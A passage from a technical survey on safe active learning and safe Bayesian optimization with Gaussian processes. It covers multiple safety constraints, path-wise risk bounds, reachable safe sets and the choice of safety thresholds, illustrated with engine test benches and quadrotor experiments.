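The separate tests are stricter than requiring a joint probability of at least (1 − α)^J, although Li and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Suppose input A, which satisfies the first limit with a probability of 99.4 percent, has an estimate of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for a second safety function. The lower bound for the second function is −0.08, so A fails. Yet A satisfies both limits with a probability of 95.8 percent, which is above the joint threshold of 95.5 percent. An engineer who cares only about the total risk could therefore test the joint probability directly and accept more inputs.

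The Lipschitz rule extends to several limits in a similar way. In the version of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the rule must show from some safe input that x′ meets each limit, but it can use a different input for each one. They also avoid the product (1 − α)^J by treating the performance measure and all safety functions as one function with an extra input, the function's index, and choosing β so that all the intervals hold together with probability 1 − δ. This makes β larger, because it has to account for the readings of every function. With two limits and a separate performance measure, ten experiments count as 30 readings in the information gain.

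It is also possible to merge the limits before fitting any GP. Schillinger rescales each supervised quantity z, such as a temperature or a pressure, to

(z − z_max)/(z_min − z_max),

which is 1 at the harmless value z_min, 0 at the limit z_max and negative beyond it. He then takes the smallest of these numbers as the safety function. With z_min = 0 this is the earlier formula for the rail pressure, which gave 0.5 at 9 MPa. If the exhaust temperature is 800 °C at the same time, on a scale from 600 to 900 °C, its value is 0.33, and so the safety function is 0.33. The learner then needs only one GP and one test, so the guarantee does not weaken as limits are added. But the smallest of several smooth functions has a kink wherever a different limit becomes the critical one, and a GP with a squared exponential kernel models kinks badly. The merged number also hides how close the other quantities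 are to their limits.

### The true value or the next reading

All the rules so far ask whether the true value g(x) is above the threshold. The stricter version asks the same of the next reading, which also contains noise with standard deviation s. The learner then accepts x when

μ(x) − β√(σ²(x) + s²) ≥ h.

With s = 0.3, the next reading at A has a standard deviation of √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. The lower bound is 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so A is exactly on the boundary and would fail with slightly more noise.

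The two versions differ more as the learner collects data, because σ(x) shrinks and s does not. If the reading has to stay above the threshold, the estimate must be at least h + βs, or 0.6 in this example, no matter how often the learner measures. If only the true value has to stay above it, the learner can accept an input with an estimate of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, even though about 26 percent of the readings there would fall below zero.

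The right version depends on where the noise comes from. If a pressure sensor is noisy but the pressure itself is steady, a reading over the limit does no harm, and safety depends on the true value. If the machine behaves differently from one run to the next, a bad reading records something that really happened. This was the case in the quadrotor experiments of Berkenkamp and colleagues, where overhead cameras measured the drone accurately and the noise came mostly from small differences in its starting position. Their rule nevertheless tests g, which here is the average over many flights with the same controller settings, so a setting can pass even if a fair number of individual flights fall short. When both kinds of noise are present, s should include only the variation in the machine itself.

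Authors do not always say whether their safety condition applies to the noisy safety values or to the noise-free function. Li and colleagues state that the noisy values should respect the thresholds, but they test the noise-free function when estimating the safe set. Schillinger writes his condition in terms of the safety function, while his general formula for the GP's predicted variance includes the noise. A learner that used this variance in the condition would apply the stricter version. With β = 2.33 and a noise variance of 0.01, his starting value for a safety function scaled to between −1 and 1, the learner could never accept an input with an estimated safety value below 0.23.

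### Learning safety from labels

Some test benches report only whether an experiment was acceptable, so the learner has to infer the boundary of the safe set from labels instead of numbers. Schillinger's comparison on 80 artificial points, mentioned earlier, covered three kinds of hull as well as the classifier and the GP.

| Method | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest box around the safe points | Safe points | Separates safe from unsafe poorly |
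| Convex hull | Safe points | Better, but still misclassifies some points |
| Non-convex hull | Safe points | Separates them, with a tight boundary around the safe points |
| Two-class classifier | Safe and unsafe points | Separates them well |
| GP fitted to numerical safety values | Safe points with their values | As good as the classifier |

A convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the given points. If the true safe set has a dent, the hull covers the dent and so includes unsafe inputs. Convex hulls also take a lot of computation when there are many inputs. A non-convex hull can follow the dent, but any hull ends at the outermost points measured so far and gives the learner no reason to judge inputs beyond them safe. Hulls are therefore more useful for describing a safe region after the measurements than for exploring one.

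A two-class classifier can place the boundary between the outermost safe points and the nearest unsafe ones, but it needs measurements of unsafe points to do so. Schillinger describes a method from engine calibration called online design of experiments with constraint modeling (ODCM), which works through a prepared list of points, usually starting near a safe center. It fits a GP to labels of 1 for safe points and 0 for unsafe ones, and skips a point if the predicted label is below a cut-off. Far from the data the prediction is 0.5, and the cut-off in his experiments was 0.4, so ODCM measures points there instead of skipping them. With a higher cut-off, it would skip many points at the beginning, when it has hardly any data.

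This is the opposite of the confidence rule, which treats an unknown input as unsafe until the data show otherwise. In a small example with one input and five measured points, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 extended the accepted range from 0.49 to 0.66. ODCM suits a test bench that can catch violations in time, but not a machine that a single violation would destroy.

### A continuous health signal

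Numerical safety measurements let the learner detect that it is approaching a limit before it crosses it. Suppose it has measured at three inputs, spaced half a length-scale apart, and the next candidate is a quarter of a length-scale beyond the last. The prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, h = 0 and β = 2. If the readings were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the lower bound at the new input is 0.19, so the learner can go ahead. If they were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the lower bound is −0.25, so it has to stop. A classifier would receive three "safe" labels in both cases, so it could detect the decline only by crossing the limit.

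According to Schillinger, a learner that uses continuous values measures fewer unsafe points as it explores. On the real fuel system, the GP with continuous values also misclassified fewer points than ODCM's classifier.

Schreiter and colleagues designed their method for systems that give numerical safety values for some inputs and only labels for others. Their safety function, which they call a discriminative function, describes the health of the system on a scale from about −1 to 1, with positive values for safe inputs and negative values for unsafe ones. Schillinger gives two examples of incomplete safety information. In one, an engine may tolerate a slightly excessive temperature long enough for a measurement, but a large excess would damage it, so the test bench stops the run and yields only the label "unsafe". In the other, the engine runs on extra fuel to protect its components, and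 a sensor measures the ratio of air to fuel. A ratio of 1 shows that the engine is safe but not how safe, while values between about 0.7 and 1 show how close it is to stalling.

Schreiter and colleagues combine regression and classification in one GP to use both kinds of data. With labels in the data, the distribution of g(x) is no longer normal, so they approximate it with a normal distribution and then apply the confidence rule as usual. The confidence rule is therefore only approximately equivalent to the probability rule in their method.

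Labels also give the learner little information. In an artificial example by Schillinger, the learner using the combined model chose five unsafe inputs in a row, all close together, before it found a safe one. An "unsafe" label shows only that g is below zero at that input, possibly just barely, so an input right next to it can still look acceptable under the model. The failed experiments also returned no task output, so the model of the task was still most uncertain in the same place and the learner went back to it.

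This was another reason Schillinger switched to an ordinary GP, so he had to handle failed experiments separately. For the fuel system, the learner tried other points near the unsafe one until it found a safe point. When he tuned a controller, he entered a fixed value, such as −0.1, for each failed trial. A more negative value keeps the learner further from the failure. He concedes that an invented value violates the GP's assumption of normally distributed noise, although the method performed well in that application.

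The choice of health signal also affects how close to the limit the learner will go. Suppose σ(x) is 0.1 near the boundary and β = 2, so the estimated health signal has to be at least 0.2. If the signal falls by 1 per unit of distance, the learner stops 0.2 units before the limit. If it falls by 0.2 per unit, the learner stops 1 unit before the limit. Schillinger observes that exploration is faster but riskier with a steep signal than with a shallow one. An engineer could in principle shape the signal to get the desired caution, but has to define it before the first measurement, when nobody knows how the machine's health depends on its inputs.

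## Judging a continuous path instead of a single input

All the rules so far judge one input at a time, as if the learner could switch directly between any two settings. A real engine going from 2,000 to 3,000 revolutions per minute passes through every speed in between, and an unsafe speed on the way can do as much damage as an unsafe final speed.

Safety can depend on recent inputs as well as the present one. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* gives the example of engine temperature, which depends on both current and earlier speed and load, for instance after braking. A setting that is safe when the engine approaches it slowly may be unsafe when the engine reaches it quickly. The learner therefore has to judge the whole path, including how fast the inputs change.

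### Inputs with a history

Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, developed the method that later work on paths builds on. They presented it at a conference in 2018 and corrected some of its results in 2024. Their GP takes as its input a list of the latest settings,

xₖ = (uₖ, uₖ₋₁, …, uₖ₋ᵣ₊₁),

where uₖ contains the settings at time step k, such as speed and pump actuation, and r is the number of steps that matter. Engineers call this a nonlinear exogenous (NX) structure. The learner can choose only uₖ, because the rest of the list has already happened.

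The learner builds its path from short sections, such as ramps. A ramp starts at u₀, where the last one ended, and moves in m equal steps to an endpoint η, which keeps the choice simple because the learner only has to choose η. Suppose the engine has been running at 2,000 rpm and a ramp takes five steps. On a ramp to 2,500 rpm, the engine reaches 2,400 at the fourth step, and its last four speeds are 2,400, 2,300, 2,200 and 2,100. On a ramp to 3,000 rpm, it reaches 2,400 at the second step, and its last four speeds are 2,400, 2,200, 2,000 and 2,000. The GP treats these two histories as different inputs, so it can learn that one is safe and the other is not.

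The related NARX structure (AR for "autoregressive") also includes past outputs, such as the last few pressures. This makes planning harder, because the learner does not know the outputs along a path it has not driven. Zimmer and colleagues suggest using the GP's mean predictions for these outputs, which treats uncertain predictions as exact.

### Why separate checks do not add up

A section of a path is safe only if every point on it is safe. Suppose a section has 20 points, and each is safe with probability 0.977, which corresponds to β = 2 in the pointwise probability rule. If the errors at the 20 points are independent, the whole section is safe with probability 0.977²⁰, or about 0.63. The same arithmetic applies to a simulated four-legged robot walking down a narrow corridor in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), where a guarantee of about 90 percent per step shrinks to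 12 percent over 20 steps.

On a real path, however, the errors at neighboring points tend to be similar. In the extreme case, a single error shifts all 20 values together, so the whole section is safe with probability 0.977, the same as any one of its points.

Most paths lie between these extremes. Suppose the estimate is two standard deviations above the threshold all along the path, and the correlation between errors follows a squared exponential kernel. The risk of a violation is at most the risk at the starting point, 0.023, plus the expected number of times g crosses below the threshold, which is 0.0215 per length-scale. The whole path is therefore safe with probability at least 0.956 if it is one length-scale long and at least 0.87 if it is five, however many points the learner checks.

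Raising the pointwise level instead makes the test stricter than necessary. To guarantee a joint safety probability of 0.977 for 20 independent points, β has to rise from 2 to 3.05. On a path one length-scale long, 2.3 would be enough, and a learner using 3.05 would reject sections that are safe enough to measure.

Zimmer and colleagues therefore compute the joint probability directly. With h = 0, a section passes if

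P(g(x₁) ≥ 0, …, g(xₘ) ≥ 0) > 1 − α,

where α is now the tolerated risk for the whole section. The GP supplies the means at the m points and their full covariance matrix, so the calculation includes the correlations.

### Choosing the next section

Among the endpoints whose ramps pass this test, the learner picks the one that maximizes the determinant of the task model's covariance matrix over the ramp. The determinant is large when the predictions along the ramp are uncertain and do not duplicate one another.

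This constraint covers safety only up to the end of the next ramp. A safe ramp may end at a point from which every further ramp is too risky, and even staying there changes the recent history.

To cover a campaign of N sections, Zimmer and colleagues add up the sections' risks and set α = δ/N, so a failure probability of 5 percent over 250 sections requires α = 0.0002 for each. The theorem assumes that the GP quantifies its uncertainty correctly, and a reviewer of the paper for NIPS 2018 asked what "correctly" meant. The paper defines it by how often the interval at a single point contains the true value. The joint probability also depends on the correlations between points, so these must be right too.

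### The rail-pressure test

The main test used a fuel-injection system like the one described earlier, this time including its dynamics. The rail pressure depended on seven numbers: the engine speed now and at the three previous steps, and the pump actuation now, one step ago and three steps ago. The limit was again 18 MPa. For a pressure p, the safety value was 1 − exp((p − 18)/c), where the constant c sets how steeply the value falls near the limit. With c = 2 MPa, the value is 0.86 at 14 MPa, 0.63 at 16 MPa and 0 at 18 MPa. Zimmer and colleagues gave the safety GP a prior mean of −2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, so that unexplored regions counted as unsafe.

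The learner started with 25 sections around a point an expert had chosen, then planned 250 ramps of five points each. Over five repetitions, it improved its model and mapped the safe region faster than a baseline that picked at random among ramps that passed the safety test. In a separate simulation without the safety constraint, violations averaged more than 40 percent.

The rail-pressure comparison used a loose safety level, with α = 0.8 in the corrected paper and 0.5 in the original. By the paper's definition, α = 0.8 lets a section pass with a 20 percent chance of being safe. Perhaps Zimmer and colleagues meant 0.8 as the required probability of safety, which would make α 0.2. Either way, the theorem guarantees nothing, because even 250 risks of 0.2 add up to 50, far above 1. The test shows that the learner can explore efficiently along ramps, but it gives no evidence of safety at strict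 levels. The NIPS reviewers also objected to random selection as the only baseline and asked for computing times. The final paper says only that the method is fast enough for real-time use.

*Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* repeated the test using a formula for the rail pressure. Its learner chose each time step separately and required a 0.977 probability of safety at each point, so it did not need the joint calculation. In 100 runs of 1,000 steps, 97.5 percent of the points were safe when the learner measured where it was most uncertain, and 99.2 percent were safe under the paper's own selection rule. The first rate is slightly below the required 97.7 percent and the second is above it, but they amount to about 25 and 8 unsafe points per run.

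### The cost of checking a small risk

The joint probability has no closed formula, so Zimmer and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw many random versions of g along the section from the GP, each consistent with the data, and count how many fall below the threshold at any point.

Sampling works well for large risks but badly for small ones. If the true risk is 0.001, 1,000 samples contain one unsafe version on average, and often none or two. To estimate a risk to within about 10 percent of its value, the computer needs about 900 samples if the risk is 0.1, 100,000 if it is 0.001, and 500,000 if it is 0.0002, the level the campaign guarantee required. The optimizer repeats the check for every endpoint it considers, while the test bench and its staff wait.

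The computation per sample grows with the square of the number of points per section. Using few points reduces this work, but violations between them can go undetected. If a five-step ramp covers ten length-scales, its points are two length-scales apart and almost uncorrelated. With the estimate two standard deviations above the threshold, the probability that all five points are safe is 0.89, but the probability that the continuous path is safe is only about 0.78. Zimmer, Driess and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Discretization for Evaluation of Probabilistic Cost Functions*, propose choosing the points adaptively for this reason.

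### A bound from the median

Tebbe and colleagues found a way to bound a small risk without observing rare events. They sample the same random versions of g but use them to estimate a median, which takes far fewer samples.

They first rescale each sampled version. If μ(t) is the GP's estimate at position t on the path and Z(t) is the sampled value, the rescaled value is

X(t) = (μ(t) − Z(t)) / μ(t).

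X(t) is the shortfall below the estimate, as a fraction of the estimate's distance from the threshold. Its mean is zero at every point on the path, and it reaches 1 exactly where the sampled version hits the threshold. A version is therefore unsafe if its largest X(t), called the supremum, is at least 1. The rescaling requires the estimate to be positive along the whole path. If the estimate is not positive somewhere, the risk is at least 50 percent and the learner rejects the path anyway.

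A known result, the Borell–TIS inequality, then limits how far the supremum can rise above its median. The chance of a large excess is no greater than for a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the largest one found anywhere on the path. With q for the median of the supremum and v for the largest standard deviation of X(t), the bound is

P(path is unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − q)/v).

The GP formulas give v at the chosen points without any sampling, so only q has to come from the samples.

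Suppose the estimate is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.25 along a path of three length-scales. Then v is 0.25 and the median q is about 0.2, so the bound is 1 − Φ(3.2), or 0.0007. This is more than three times the true risk of about 0.0002, but the path still passes at α = 0.001. With 400 samples, the true median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the sampled suprema with about 95 percent confidence. Those samples would most likely include no unsafe version at all, so counting unsafe versions would be a poor way to estimate a risk this small.

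Tebbe and colleagues also adapt the number of samples to the difficulty of the case. The computer starts with 100 samples and doubles the total until it can determine, with high confidence, whether the risk is above or below α. If it reaches a preset maximum without a decision, the learner rejects the path. Their preferred version runs the median bound and ordinary counting on the same samples. Either can accept a path, but only counting can reject one, because the bound may exceed α on a safe path.

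*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* measures how conservative such bounds can be. It uses a version of the inequality based on the mean of the supremum, which Tebbe and colleagues had found to be looser than the median version. In a noise-free simulation with an allowed failure probability of 10 percent, the inequality gave β = 6.45, while reading the value directly off the sampled suprema gave 4.73. The smaller multiplier recovered 75 percent of the true safe set, compared with 63 percent for the larger one. But the direct method needs at least 999 samples at a failure probability of 0.001, so the number of samples required again grows as the permitted risk shrinks.

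### More measurements in the same time

Tebbe and colleagues gave each method the same computing time and compared how much it learned. On a simulated function with two inputs, the median bound allowed up to 6.5 times as many measurements as ordinary Monte Carlo. They also ran the rail-pressure system, with these average results over ten runs at α = 0.001:

| Method | Sections measured | Model error (root mean square) | Inputs correctly judged safe or unsafe | Unsafe training points |
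|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, fixed sample size | 12.5 | 11.7 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Monte Carlo, adaptive | 94.9 | 11.5 | 56% | 6.1 |
| Median bound, adaptive | 131.1 | 11.1 | 61% | 7.8 |
| Both combined | 134.3 | 10.9 | 62% | 10.8 |

The combined method measured almost eleven times as many sections as the fixed one, but its model error was only 7 percent lower. The fixed method was also easy to beat because it drew about 3.3 million samples for every check, a number chosen to make it reliable at strict safety levels. The combined method measured about 40 percent more sections than adaptive Monte Carlo.

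The unsafe points are more troubling. At α = 0.001, 134 sections should include 0.13 unsafe ones on average. Even if every unsafe section contributed five unsafe points, 10.8 points would mean about two unsafe sections, some 16 times the permitted number. Too few samples cannot explain this, because the fixed method produced unsafe points at a similar rate per section. More likely, the GP did not describe the rail pressure well enough, in which case calculating the risk faster only lets the learner make the same mistakes more often.

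### When the system's own motion decides the path

With ramps, the learner sets every input along the path, but in other systems it can choose only where to start, and the system's dynamics determine the rest. For this case, Glass, Ensinger and Zimmer (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations*, model the unknown rate of change with a GP. They draw complete rate functions from the GP, compute the path each implies, and count how many paths stay within the limits throughout. In a simulated oscillator whose two state variables had to stay between −4 and 4, the learner had a good model after two or three runs, well ahead of random choice. The median bound does not apply directly, because the states along such a path are generally not normally distributed, even though the rate function is a GP.

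In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) explain that taking the worst case at each step and continuing from there is too cautious, because it lets the unknown dynamics be a different function at each step, although the real system follows the same one throughout. They sample whole functions instead and prove how many are needed for at least one to lie within ε of the truth everywhere, with probability 1 − δ. A margin around each sampled path then covers the remaining error and the disturbances. Unlike the ramp method, their controller also ensures that a safe plan still exists at the next step.

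The required number of functions is

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C+φ)),

where C grows with the possible distance between the GP's mean and the true function, measured by an RKHS norm, and φ grows as ε shrinks. With δ = 0.05, N is about 81,000 if C + φ is 10, and 1.8 billion if it is 20. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also samples dynamics from a GP, concedes that its own bound can be large and reports that far fewer samples gave safe behavior in practice. A user who relies on the smaller number gives up the formal guarantee.

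These methods differ in whether they assume the system can return to a safe starting point between experiments, which a car on a track or a drone in flight often cannot do. Prajapat and Köhler (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, prove that a learner can stay safe with high probability in one uninterrupted run and learn the dynamics in finite time, to a chosen tolerance limited by the noise.

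## How the threshold limits what can be reached

The safety threshold h determines which inputs are safe and limits which of them a learner can find. A learner moves only to inputs it has certified as safe using earlier ones, and where g(x) is close to h, its readings are too noisy to show that g(x) is still above h. Sui and colleagues worked out how far a learner can explore when it judges inputs one at a time.

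### The one-step reachability operator

Suppose the learner has measured at a safe input x′ until it knows g(x′) to an accuracy of ε. It can then rely on a value of at least g(x′) − ε there. With this value in place of the lower confidence bound, the Lipschitz rule certifies another input x if

g(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h.

Sui and colleagues define a one-step reachability operator, R_ε. For any set S of safe inputs, R_ε(S) contains S and every input x that meets this condition for at least one x′ in S. Applying R_ε to the seed set gives the inputs that the learner can certify from the seed, and applying it again gives those it can certify from that larger set. The reachable safe set is the limit of applying R_ε repeatedly.

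With g(x) = 1 − x, h = 0, L = 2, ε = 0.1 and a seed at x = 0, the inputs are truly safe up to x = 1. At the seed, g is 1, but the learner can rely only on a value of 0.9, so it can move a distance of 0.9/2 = 0.45. At x = 0.45 it can rely on a value of 0.45, which takes it to 0.675, and the third step takes it to 0.79. Each step halves the remaining distance to 0.9, so the learner can get arbitrarily close to 0.9 but never past it. With h = 0.5, the learner reaches 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 in its first three steps and approaches 0.4, while the true limit is 0.5.

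In both cases the learner ends up 0.1 short, because it can only move on from an input where g is above h + ε. This margin in the value of g is fixed at ε, but the corresponding distance depends on the slope. If g fell by only 0.2 per unit near the limit, the learner would stop 0.5 units short.

The Lipschitz constant L affects the speed. The table shows the example with h = 0 for different values of L.

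| L | First three steps | Steps to come within 0.01 of the limit at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (limit reached) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.675, 0.79 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.225, 0.39, 0.52 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.09, 0.17, 0.24 | 43 |

The true slope is 1, so L = 1 is the smallest valid value. With L = 0.5, the learner would certify every point up to x = 1.8 as safe in its first step, although g(1.8) = −0.8.

SafeOpt works on a finite grid of inputs, so L also affects how far the learner gets. Each step must cover at least one grid spacing, which requires g to exceed h + ε by at least L times that spacing. If the inputs in the example are 0.05 apart, the learner stops at 0.85 with L = 2 and at 0.45 with L = 10. Reducing the spacing to 0.01 moves these limits to 0.89 and 0.81. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) also notes that a finer grid improves exploration. *Safe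 Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used 10,000 combinations of two controller settings in its first quadrotor experiments, or about seven grid steps per length-scale.

### Why a learner cannot go further

Sui and colleagues state that no algorithm that learns g only up to ε will ever certify an input outside the reachable safe set. The reason is that a more dangerous function would fit everything the learner knows. In the example with h = 0, this function is 0.9 − x up to x = 0.9, where it reaches zero, and falls at a rate of 2 after that. At x = 0.95 it is −0.1, while g is 0.05. The two functions differ by only ε wherever the learner may measure, so it cannot tell them apart. If it certified 0.95 when the true function was g, it would also do so when the true function was the other one, and 0.95 would then be unsafe.

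This argument assumes that L is all the learner knows about g away from its measurements. If it also knew that g repeats with a fixed period, it could certify inputs a whole period away without certifying anything in between. The bound on the RKHS norm can also limit g more tightly than L does. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces L·d with the norm times a distance computed from the kernel. For a squared exponential kernel with σ₀ = 1 and a norm of 1, g can then fall by at most 0.89 over one length-scale and 1.31 over two, whereas the matching Lipschitz constant would allow falls of 1 and 2.

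Bottero and colleagues define the reachable safe set without using L. They consider every GP whose confidence intervals contain the true function and whose uncertainty is below ε on the inputs reached so far. An input belongs to their set if all of these GPs would eventually certify it as safe, so the set's size depends on how far beyond its data a GP can certify inputs.

The margin ε is harder to avoid than the dependence on L. A learner that cannot distinguish g from g − ε cannot certify as safe any input where g is below h + ε, whatever else it knows.

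SafeOpt reaches the whole reachable safe set. If the estimated safe set does not yet cover it, at least one missing input is a single step away. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that after finitely many more measurements, the relevant intervals are narrower than ε and the learner certifies a new input as safe. If it keeps measuring, it can go slightly further, up to the limit for ε = 0. In the example, the estimated safe set therefore ends between 0.9 and 1.0.

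The number of measurements rises steeply as ε shrinks. Here ε is the full width of the confidence interval, 2βσ, because the estimate may itself be too low by βσ, which puts the lower bound 2βσ below the true value. After n readings at one input, σ is roughly s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The learner therefore needs about

n = (2βs/ε)²

readings there. With β = 2 and s = 0.5, this is 400 readings for ε = 0.1 and 1,600 for ε = 0.05.

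The general guarantee of Sui and colleagues is much looser. It holds once the number of measurements t satisfies

t/(β²γₜ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

where γₜ is the maximum information gain, N is the number of inputs the learner could reach if it knew g exactly, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²). On the grid with a spacing of 0.05, N is 20 and the right side is about 10,400. With β = 2, the bound is about 42,000 times γₜ, although 400 readings at each of the 20 inputs, or 8,000 in all, would be enough. A finer grid lets the learner get further but increases N, so the guarantee takes longer to apply.

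### A dip between two safe regions

The safety function can also fall and then rise. Suppose g equals 1 − x up to x = 0.7, where it is 0.3, and then rises at the same rate to 1 at x = 1.4. The seed is still at 0, with L = 2 and ε = 0.1.

The learner cannot jump over the dip. If it can certify x from x′, then g is at least h + ε at every input between them, because L is a true bound on the slope. The learner can therefore cross the dip only if its lowest value is above h + ε, which here means h must be below 0.2.

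| h | Truly safe inputs | Limit of the learner's reach | Steps needed to reach 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all from 0 to 1.4 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 0.19 | all from 0 to 1.4 | 1.4 | 17 |
| 0.21 | all from 0 to 1.4 | 0.69 | impossible |
| 0.31 | all except 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.59 | impossible |

Raising h from 0.19 to 0.21 makes half the range unreachable, although every input in it is still safe. If the best setting is in that half, the learner will miss it. More accurate measurements can make that half reachable again as long as h is below 0.3. At h = 0.21, ε has to fall below 0.09, which takes about 500 readings per input instead of 400. At h = 0.29, it has to fall below 0.01, which takes 40,000. On a grid, the limit on h is lower. With a spacing of 0.05, the learner can reach the far half only if h is at most 0.1.

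With two or more inputs, the learner may be able to go around a dip in g. It can explore the connected region around its seed where g is above h + ε. Raising h + ε can split one such region into two. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) describes the connected part of the safe set around the seed as the best one can hope for. Its method searches along one straight line at a time and can fail on a U-shaped safe set, even though SafeOpt can follow the bend.

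*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic systems, shows this failure with SafeOpt. Its test function has two safe regions, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best setting overall is at 14. SafeOpt started in the first region and safely found the best setting there, but could not reach the one at 14.

A learner needs additional information to begin exploring beyond a region it cannot certify as safe. One source is data from a similar system. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tuned simulated mobile-phone antennas, starting each with data from another that had behaved similarly. In one run, this gave the learner three separate safe regions to explore. The safety of the extra regions depends on how similar the two antennas are. (Their printed formula for the reachable safe set omits the distance term, so taken literally it would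 certify every input as soon as g exceeded h + ε at one of them.) *GoSafe* (2021), which works with pairs of controller settings and starting states, adds a global reachability operator to SafeOpt's local one. It provably converges to the best setting in the resulting larger set.

Some papers define the target without requiring a path to it from the seed. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) compares its learner with the best input where g(x) ≥ h + ε. For g(x) = 1 − x, the inputs that meet this condition are the same range, from 0 to 0.9, but if g has a dip, they also include the far side of it. The learner first measures at random within the seed set, and it can certify the best input once βσ at that input is at most ε/2. With a single seed input and the squared exponential kernel used earlier, σ never falls below 0.79 one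 length-scale away, so this phase cannot certify a distant optimum. The target is realistic only if measurements in the seed set give enough information about the rest of the range.

### Threshold, confidence and accuracy

Three easily confused settings affect how cautious a learner appears. The threshold h defines what counts as harm. The confidence level, which the user sets through β, α or δ, determines how sure the learner must be that an input is safe. The accuracy ε describes how well the learner can estimate g, given the noise and the number of readings.

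In the first example, where g(x) = 1 − x, all three can have the same effect:

| Settings | ε | Limit of the learner's reach |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0, β = 2, 400 readings per input | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| h raised to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| β raised to 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Readings cut to 100 per input | 0.2 | 0.8 |

More readings can make up for a higher β. With β = 4 and 1,600 readings per input, the limit returns to 0.9. But if h is 0.1, no number of readings can get the learner past x = 0.9, because the inputs beyond it now count as harmful. An engineer who is unsure where damage begins should adjust h, since readings of g do not contain that information. If the worry is that noise could make a bad input look safe, the engineer should adjust β instead.

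Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses δ for the accuracy, though δ usually stands for the failure probability. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) uses β with a bar over it for the accuracy. Castell Blasco and Bouton list a threshold of 0.4, a β of 2 and a noise variance of 0.00001 for their safety function. Their formula multiplies σ by the square root of β, so their interval extends only 1.41 standard deviations on each side. An input at the edge of the estimated safe set then has a 7.9 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 2.3 percent if the multiplier were 2.

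SafeOpt does not take ε as a setting. Its guarantee holds for any ε, and the user can stop the run when the widest interval among the candidates is narrower than a chosen ε. Other algorithms require the user to choose the accuracy at the start. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* points out that a user can get as close to the safe optimum as desired by running the algorithm longer.

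Because ε has the same units as g, one value may not suit several safety functions. An accuracy of 0.1 is strict for a pressure in megapascals but may be useless for an angular velocity that stays within 0.1 of its limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the readings or dividing each function's uncertainty by its prior variance.

### Setting a threshold from a physical limit

In the simplest case, the threshold is a physical limit, such as a critical temperature in a chemical reactor, an example from Stenger and colleagues. Even then, there may be more than one value to choose from. Schillinger distinguishes the maximum output a system physically allows from the output at which the test bench starts an emergency shutdown.

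Engineers often set the working limit below the physical one, and the learner then adds its own margin. If the rail pressure may not exceed 18 MPa and the learner can determine it to within 0.3 MPa, it can explore up to 17.7 MPa. With a working limit of 17 MPa, it stops at 16.7 MPa. The engineers' margin makes sense if the true limit is uncertain or the pressure fluctuates during a run. If it only covers sensor noise, it duplicates the learner's margin.

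The limit may also vary with the input, as an engine might tolerate a higher temperature at some speeds than at others. Bottero and colleagues note that any known threshold τ(x) fits the standard form, because the learner can treat g(x) − τ(x) as its safety function and compare it with zero. The prior then applies to this difference, so a prior mean of zero puts the expected value at every unexplored input exactly at its limit. The Lipschitz constant may also increase, because the difference can change as fast as g and τ combined.

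### Thresholds on performance

When nobody can state a physical limit, the safety threshold is often a minimum level of performance. In their 2015 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues measured how well a quadrotor moved to a new position one meter away, and set the threshold relative to the starting controller's performance. They explain that the threshold must not equal that performance, because the learner could then never certify any other controller as safe. If g at the seed is exactly h, the left side of the reachability condition is below h even at zero distance, so g at the seed must exceed h by more than ε.

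The paper's formula requires performance to be at least 0.95 times the starting value, to exclude controllers much worse than the first. But performance here is a negative cost, so if the starting controller scores −100, the threshold is −95 and that controller fails. A factor of 1.05 would match the stated aim.

A performance threshold can also measure the wrong thing. In later experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues tried a threshold based only on how closely the quadrotor followed its target position. Very aggressive controllers were classified as safe because they moved quickly to the target, but they also amplified the measurement noise. The experiment ended with a serious crash, even though the learner had respected the threshold.

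They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, since a quadrotor that oscillates around its target turns quickly. With this limit, the learner stopped before it reached the dangerous settings. But the maneuver was difficult to fly at less than 0.4 radians per second, so the safety value was usually below 0.1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. With their prior and β = 2, the learner would need five flights to certify a controller from its own readings if those readings averaged 0.4 radians per second, and 17 if they averaged 0.45. Flights with similar settings reduce these numbers. In another test, where the quadrotor flew in a circle, the tracking error could not exceed 0.2 meters, which capped the speed at 1.8 meters per second.

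### Thresholds taken from data

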